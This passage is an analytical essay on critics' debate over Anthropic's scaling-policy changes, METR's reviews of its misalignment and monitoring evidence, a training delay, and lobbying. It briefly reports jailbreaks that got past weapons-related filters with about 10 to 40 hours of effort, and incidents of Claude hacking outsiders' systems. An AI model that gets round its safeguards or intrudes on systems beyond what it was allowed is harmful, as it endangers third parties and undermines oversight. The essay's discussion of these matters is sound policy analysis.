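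Habryka acknowledges that Karnofsky has been consistent about this, but says he never heard it from the other employees he spoke to. At most, they told him that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked. He argues that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have written that down. Aysja likewise thinks people expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards and would not have predicted that it would drop the if-then structure. Mowshowitz adds that version 1 set a higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic eventually applied.

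The critics are right that a general power to amend doesn't settle the matter. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, since otherwise no promise is needed. If that harm is a good enough reason to amend the promise, outsiders can hardly rely on it. Anthropic followed its own procedure and announced the change before it had broken the old rule, and Mowshowitz thanks it for that, but it still withdrew an assurance that was valuable only because it was meant to be hard to withdraw.

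### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky has a stronger argument that keeping the promise would have been a mistake. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next set of thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the RSP to require protection against state-backed theft by then. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cites the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

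He also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. The original plan assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, so that a company could stop and point to the evidence. In practice, a company often can't show either that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to people trying to build certain weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, while its competitors raised more money and hired more people.

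Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many teams to work together against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. He doesn't think Anthropic would otherwise have made its models as resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Habryka doubted that this would stop a serious attacker and estimated that someone could get around the protections with about ten hours of effort. Others in the thread pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. A researcher involved in that work said that a later method of getting around the protections did work for biology but took about 40 hours, and that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw. Karnofsky concludes that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable.

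He says the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. Staff knew that declaring a model over the next threshold could force a pause and badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. As Daniela Amodei's husband, he has a large financial interest in the company, but this admission is more believable because it is awkward for Anthropic.

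Aysja draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate risk, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. In Aysja's view, removing the pause only lets the company release dangerous models more easily. Karnofsky replies that he was describing ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that a looser policy can reduce risk more than a stricter one. A Risk Report will probably be more honest if an unwelcome finding doesn't halt the business, but the company may then carry on even when the report honestly finds high risk.

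None of this shows that Anthropic kept its word. Habryka accepts most of Karnofsky's practical case. He called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic, given its aims, was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks it would be odd to do so only because of an ill-judged promise. He still thinks Anthropic should face consequences, because people have no reason to make promises carefully if they aren't held accountable for breaking them. That seems the best reading of the episode, and it places most of the blame on what Anthropic and its staff said in 2023 and 2024.

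The critics also no longer accept the word "commitment" from Anthropic. When Thomas wrote that the company was "committed" to further risk reporting under version 3, Habryka told him that the right word was "intending". Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic now makes only statements of intent.

### METR's review of the Risk Report

Karnofsky had argued that outsiders could judge Anthropic by the quality of its Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required outside review only at a very high level of capability, but he said the company aimed to start sooner, and it did.

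In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

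The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR also helped invent the original RSPs, so it is not a complete outsider. Even so, it published a verdict that Anthropic can't have liked, and told readers something about the company's monitoring that was not in the public report.

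A further review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), drew on much more private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A disagreement about a threshold could decide whether a company has to stop under an if-then policy, but under the new policy it mainly informs people, who must then find their own ways to put pressure on Anthropic.

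### The six-week training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. In the passage that StanislavKrym posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He says no incident prompted it, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

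In April, Mowshowitz had worried that Anthropic would use its competitors' behavior as an excuse to go ahead however great the risk. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The delay may well be costly, given how close the race is, but it is harder to call it extended. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the group's view that the essay was "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

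Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait at least 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

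Mowshowitz's response was mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he supported Amodei's position that federal law should not stop states from regulating frontier AI more strictly. He also wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes doesn't, and that even the standard it wants others to match is "woefully inadequate". By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the delay falls well short of the pause Mowshowitz described in April. But it is evidence against the stronger prediction that Anthropic would never slow its training for safety's sake. It also fits his April remark that he had more hope of a lab taking a stand now than of it keeping a promise to take one later.

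No published rule forced the delay, so it is evidence of the leaders' present judgment but doesn't commit them to delay again. In the same essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Version 1 of the RSP at least tied a pause to written safety procedures, whereas this assurance depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

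## Deference: whether Anthropic deserves more trust than other labs

Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic's leaders believe about safety, so they have to decide whether to take Amodei's assurance on trust. The usual case for doing so has four steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful lab at the frontier lowers the risk.
3. Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.
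4. Outsiders who cannot check its decisions should therefore defer to it.

Someone could accept every step of the argument except the last. A patient may sensibly choose the most careful of five surgeons and still want a second opinion on whether to operate, especially if the surgeon is paid only for operating.

### Will others build it anyway?

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that others will go ahead regardless of what Anthropic does. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz took this to affirm that Anthropic would keep racing. He broadly sided with Habryka, who wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause.

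Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, argued in *Against SURA* (October 2026) against the demand to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he calls SURA. By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters hold that a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to continue. They also hold that its employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if its rivals do not. Alexander complains that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

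Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He calls everything else Plan C. In the version he has in mind, the most safety-minded companies stay ahead, agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks many of humanity's chances lie in Plan C, and that urging careful people to quit ruins those chances for the sake of a pause that it may not make more likely.

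Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the ways things could still go well depend on Plan C. He called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the disputed actions would help both plans to some degree, and that people who quit a major lab while raising the alarm obviously do get attention. He added that the practical differences are smaller than they first appear, since both men support campaigning for a pause.

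Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one lab stop its capabilities research, on terms it defines itself, and move the staff to alignment and products. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training. Lifland recommends something similar for the United States, which would pause first, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if the talks failed.

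This is a good reply to the claim that others will go ahead anyway, because the lab would test the claim instead of assuming it. Irving also disputes that a company would agree more readily to a pause that depends on others pausing too. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, and companies rarely act on such evidence. His own plan partly shares this problem, since the lab must judge whether its pause has failed, though a fixed end date would help.

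Anthropic's stated position lies somewhere between these views. In June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work. Futurism overstated this as a call for a global pause. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company also said that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to take part. Habryka and Irving could accept that and still think one lab should go first.

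Anthropic's defenders are probably right that its competitors would carry on if the company closed tomorrow. But a leading lab can affect when those competitors build advanced AI and what governments have done by then, and both matter.

### Does a careful lab at the frontier lower the risk?

The most detailed recent criticism of Anthropic's plan is *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by a LessWrong writer who uses the name CA23. CA23 infers from the company's conduct that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause to spend its lead on alignment research. It would then complete the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step meant to make the world safe.

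CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed but grants six points in its favor:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available.
- People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power itself.
- In everyday ways, its models are "obviously" less misaligned than OpenAI's.
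- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices.

Amodei relies mainly on the last of these. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He says he has repeatedly learned that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

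The plan also requires Anthropic to have a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 expects it to have less than a month. In a comment on *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guessed with very low confidence that a well-run, year-long pause at a moderately competent company would cut the risk from about 40% to 20%. If the benefit of a pause grew in proportion to its length, one month would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points. Greenblatt's median guess at the time was that Anthropic would be three months behind the leader when it mattered.

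A lead shared by several companies could last longer, so Alexander wants the careful ones to agree on a pause, though he accepts that they may not. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic could not do much of this alone.

People also disagree about where the danger comes from. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander compares Anthropic to Ukraine. He hates war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and thinks SURA is like telling good citizens to stop voting for or donating to them. Pace responds by imagining a company that worked on AI safety while another built a doomsday device. The first company now starts building one too, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety, and Pace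 asks whether its employees should stay.

Which comparison is better depends on the main danger from powerful AI. If it is that a dictatorship or a reckless company will control the AI, Alexander's comparison to Ukraine's army is better, because that army protects Ukrainians if it wins. Pace's comparison to a doomsday device, which kills everyone no matter who owns it, is better if the main danger is that nobody can control the AI. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's leaders think the risk of misalignment is about a fifth as large as he does, and the risk from totalitarian states about twice as large. He thought this explained a lot about how the company operates. Such differences over risk also explain why CA23 can call the strategy possibly optimal if misalignment risk is negligible and still reject it.

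Among people who take misalignment seriously, different estimates of how hard alignment will be only partly explain the disagreement over racing. The "technical philosophy" post's author considered 15% a reasonable low estimate of the chance that aligning superhuman AI would require a pause of ten years or more, and thought racing looked crazy even at that figure. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, put the chance at about 5%, and both thought this difference was central to their disagreement. Greenblatt was also near 5%, but said that even 50% would not change his approach, because a one-year pause is much easier to get than a twenty-year one. The post's author largely conceded the point.

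Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for American dominance in AI, because both rest on the claim that we are the good guys and so should build the dangerous thing first. He borrows a test from Alexander's earlier writing, which praised methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing ahead fails this test, because every competitor can give the same justification. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his views. His objection means that outsiders need some evidence other than Anthropic's good intentions, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about itself.

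### Is Anthropic trying to change the circumstances?

Nate Soares argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that if Anthropic races only because others do, it should be working hard to end the race. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that if you do, you must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

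Soares thinks Amodei fails this standard even when he speaks. In September 2026, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". One interview is weak evidence about a company's conduct. But if a leader believes AI could kill everyone and wants the public to support drastic measures, he would be expected to say so when asked.

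Lobbying is better evidence because it shows what Anthropic asks for when it has a chance to shape the rules. In a message to Anthropic's staff, Samin writes that Clark talks about alignment in public but, with officials, differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk. Much of this is hard to check, though one public exchange fits it. When Senator Cory Booker asked an open-ended question about priorities, Clark said "the greatest risk is us not using it", meaning that the US government might fail to adopt AI. He did call for tests against misuse that threatened national security, but thought existing law would mostly be enough beyond that.

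On California's SB 1047, critics object most to Anthropic's request to bar enforcement until harm had occurred, because enforcement after a catastrophe is of little use if nobody survives. In a later explanation of the company's general approach, Amodei said he thought that laws written too early would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency first, so that lawmakers could use what companies disclosed to write more precise rules later. He says the company helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

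This is a reasonable policy, and Anthropic's record under it is better than the critics' account of SB 1047 suggests. But Clark had publicly attacked an earlier version of the RAISE Act, so Anthropic's support for it came late. The policy is also risky if AI improves quickly, because dangerous models could arrive before the precise rules do, and the years spent gathering evidence would then have been wasted.

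In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it would override significant parts of state law and make it enormously hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law.

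Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as legislation. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people understand a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, and his November essay opposed overriding stricter state laws. Critics can count that as a success, though they could object only because of a leak.

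### Is Anthropic more careful than its rivals?

Most of Anthropic's critics think it deserves more trust than other labs. In *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch called it "the best frontier AI lab on safety". The post lists about 20 requests. He asked Anthropic to give outside testers good access before each release and let them publish their findings. He also wanted it to disclose security incidents, stop advocating against good policy, and avoid giving people too optimistic a picture of its research on how models work internally. He said his list for any other lab would contain most of these requests "plus lots more".

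Hatfield-Dodds replied that Anthropic could not carry out many of the requests. In 2024, AI safety had no recognized auditors or agreed auditing standards. Anthropic would have had to choose among dozens of would-be auditors, protect its systems from leaks, and decide who could say what about the results. These problems were real but proved at least partly solvable. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and published unflattering conclusions. Anthropic has also set up a reward program for people who find flaws in its models and released the Trust Agreement, as Stein-Perlman had requested. Stein-Perlman decided within three days that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

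Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the fullest recent exchange on this question. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the end of the promise to pause. Amodei answered with steps that had cost the company money, including support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, strict filters against help with biological weapons, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of War. He called the chips, computing power and research spending ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

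Mowshowitz agreed that these steps had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. He considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. In his view, Anthropic can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks great if AI safety mostly requires competence and care, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if it requires much more.

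The two lists conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic takes more care than it has to in releasing and selling its models, while Calvin's mostly shows how fast it is building the next ones. A company can release and sell its models more carefully than its rivals do and still add to the danger by building new ones quickly.

Some of Anthropic's staff feel the company gets more abuse than competitors who have done less. Hatfield-Dodds called the AI safety community "by far the most hostile and least charitable environment" he spends time in. He runs his public comments past several colleagues, and says people still treat him as a liar if he misremembers something. A broader worry is that companies will learn not to make promises if critics mainly go after broken ones, since a lab that made none can't be criticized for breaking them.

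Stein-Perlman answers that he addressed Anthropic because it was the lab most likely to listen. Anthropic also gained recruits and goodwill from promises that its competitors never made, so it is fair to hold it to them. A broken promise is a reason to believe Anthropic's next promise less, but it doesn't make Anthropic more dangerous than a company that never made one. Critics who infer greater danger from broken promises are being unfair.

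### Should outsiders defer?

Hatfield-Dodds stated most plainly what deference would involve when he told Stein-Perlman that asking Anthropic to do more of something "just isn't that useful", because the company has generally thought about it and settled on the best tradeoff it can find. Another critic in the thread had often heard that Anthropic's decisions "wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes", but nobody could tell this critic what that was. Such assurances may be sincere, and confidentiality is a real burden, but a company that had reasoned badly would give outsiders the same assurances.

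Being more careful than other labs, or having weaker incentives to keep scaling, doesn't make Anthropic's judgment reliable. A commenter on the "technical philosophy" post argued that people who think it good for Anthropic to exist as long as it seems a little better than the competition can justify almost any decision to keep scaling. The same commenter pointed out that the employees who assess the risks hold shares in the company, and that a pause of months or years could destroy it.

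Some direct evidence also bears on that judgment. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking into outsiders' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. Greenblatt thought opinionated members of Anthropic's alignment team were typically closer to his view of the risk than to their leaders'. If so, anyone who wants to defer to Anthropic's experts has to choose between those who study misalignment and those who make the decisions. Greenblatt sympathized with the leaders, since they too have to decide whom to trust among people who disagree wildly.

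The critics draw different practical conclusions. Mowshowitz advises anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone to "maybe stop doing that", and ideally to tell others to stop as well. Pace's examples suggest quitting Anthropic and condemning it just as one would its competitors. Samin is less categorical about jobs, but he tells current staff to "stop deferring to Dario on politics". Irving would have employees stay but change what they work on. CA23 also advises individual employees, with the aim of improving Anthropic's effect on the world. Alexander thinks safety-minded people have no duty to leave, and his comparison with the Democrats implies that giving money and public support to the better side is also legitimate.

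None of these positions requires anyone to take Anthropic's word on things only it can see. Even Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not "harshly criticized basically every day". One commenter on Stein-Perlman's list had heard for years that labs couldn't make firm commitments but would do the right thing, and so had come to put their hopes in governments instead of companies.
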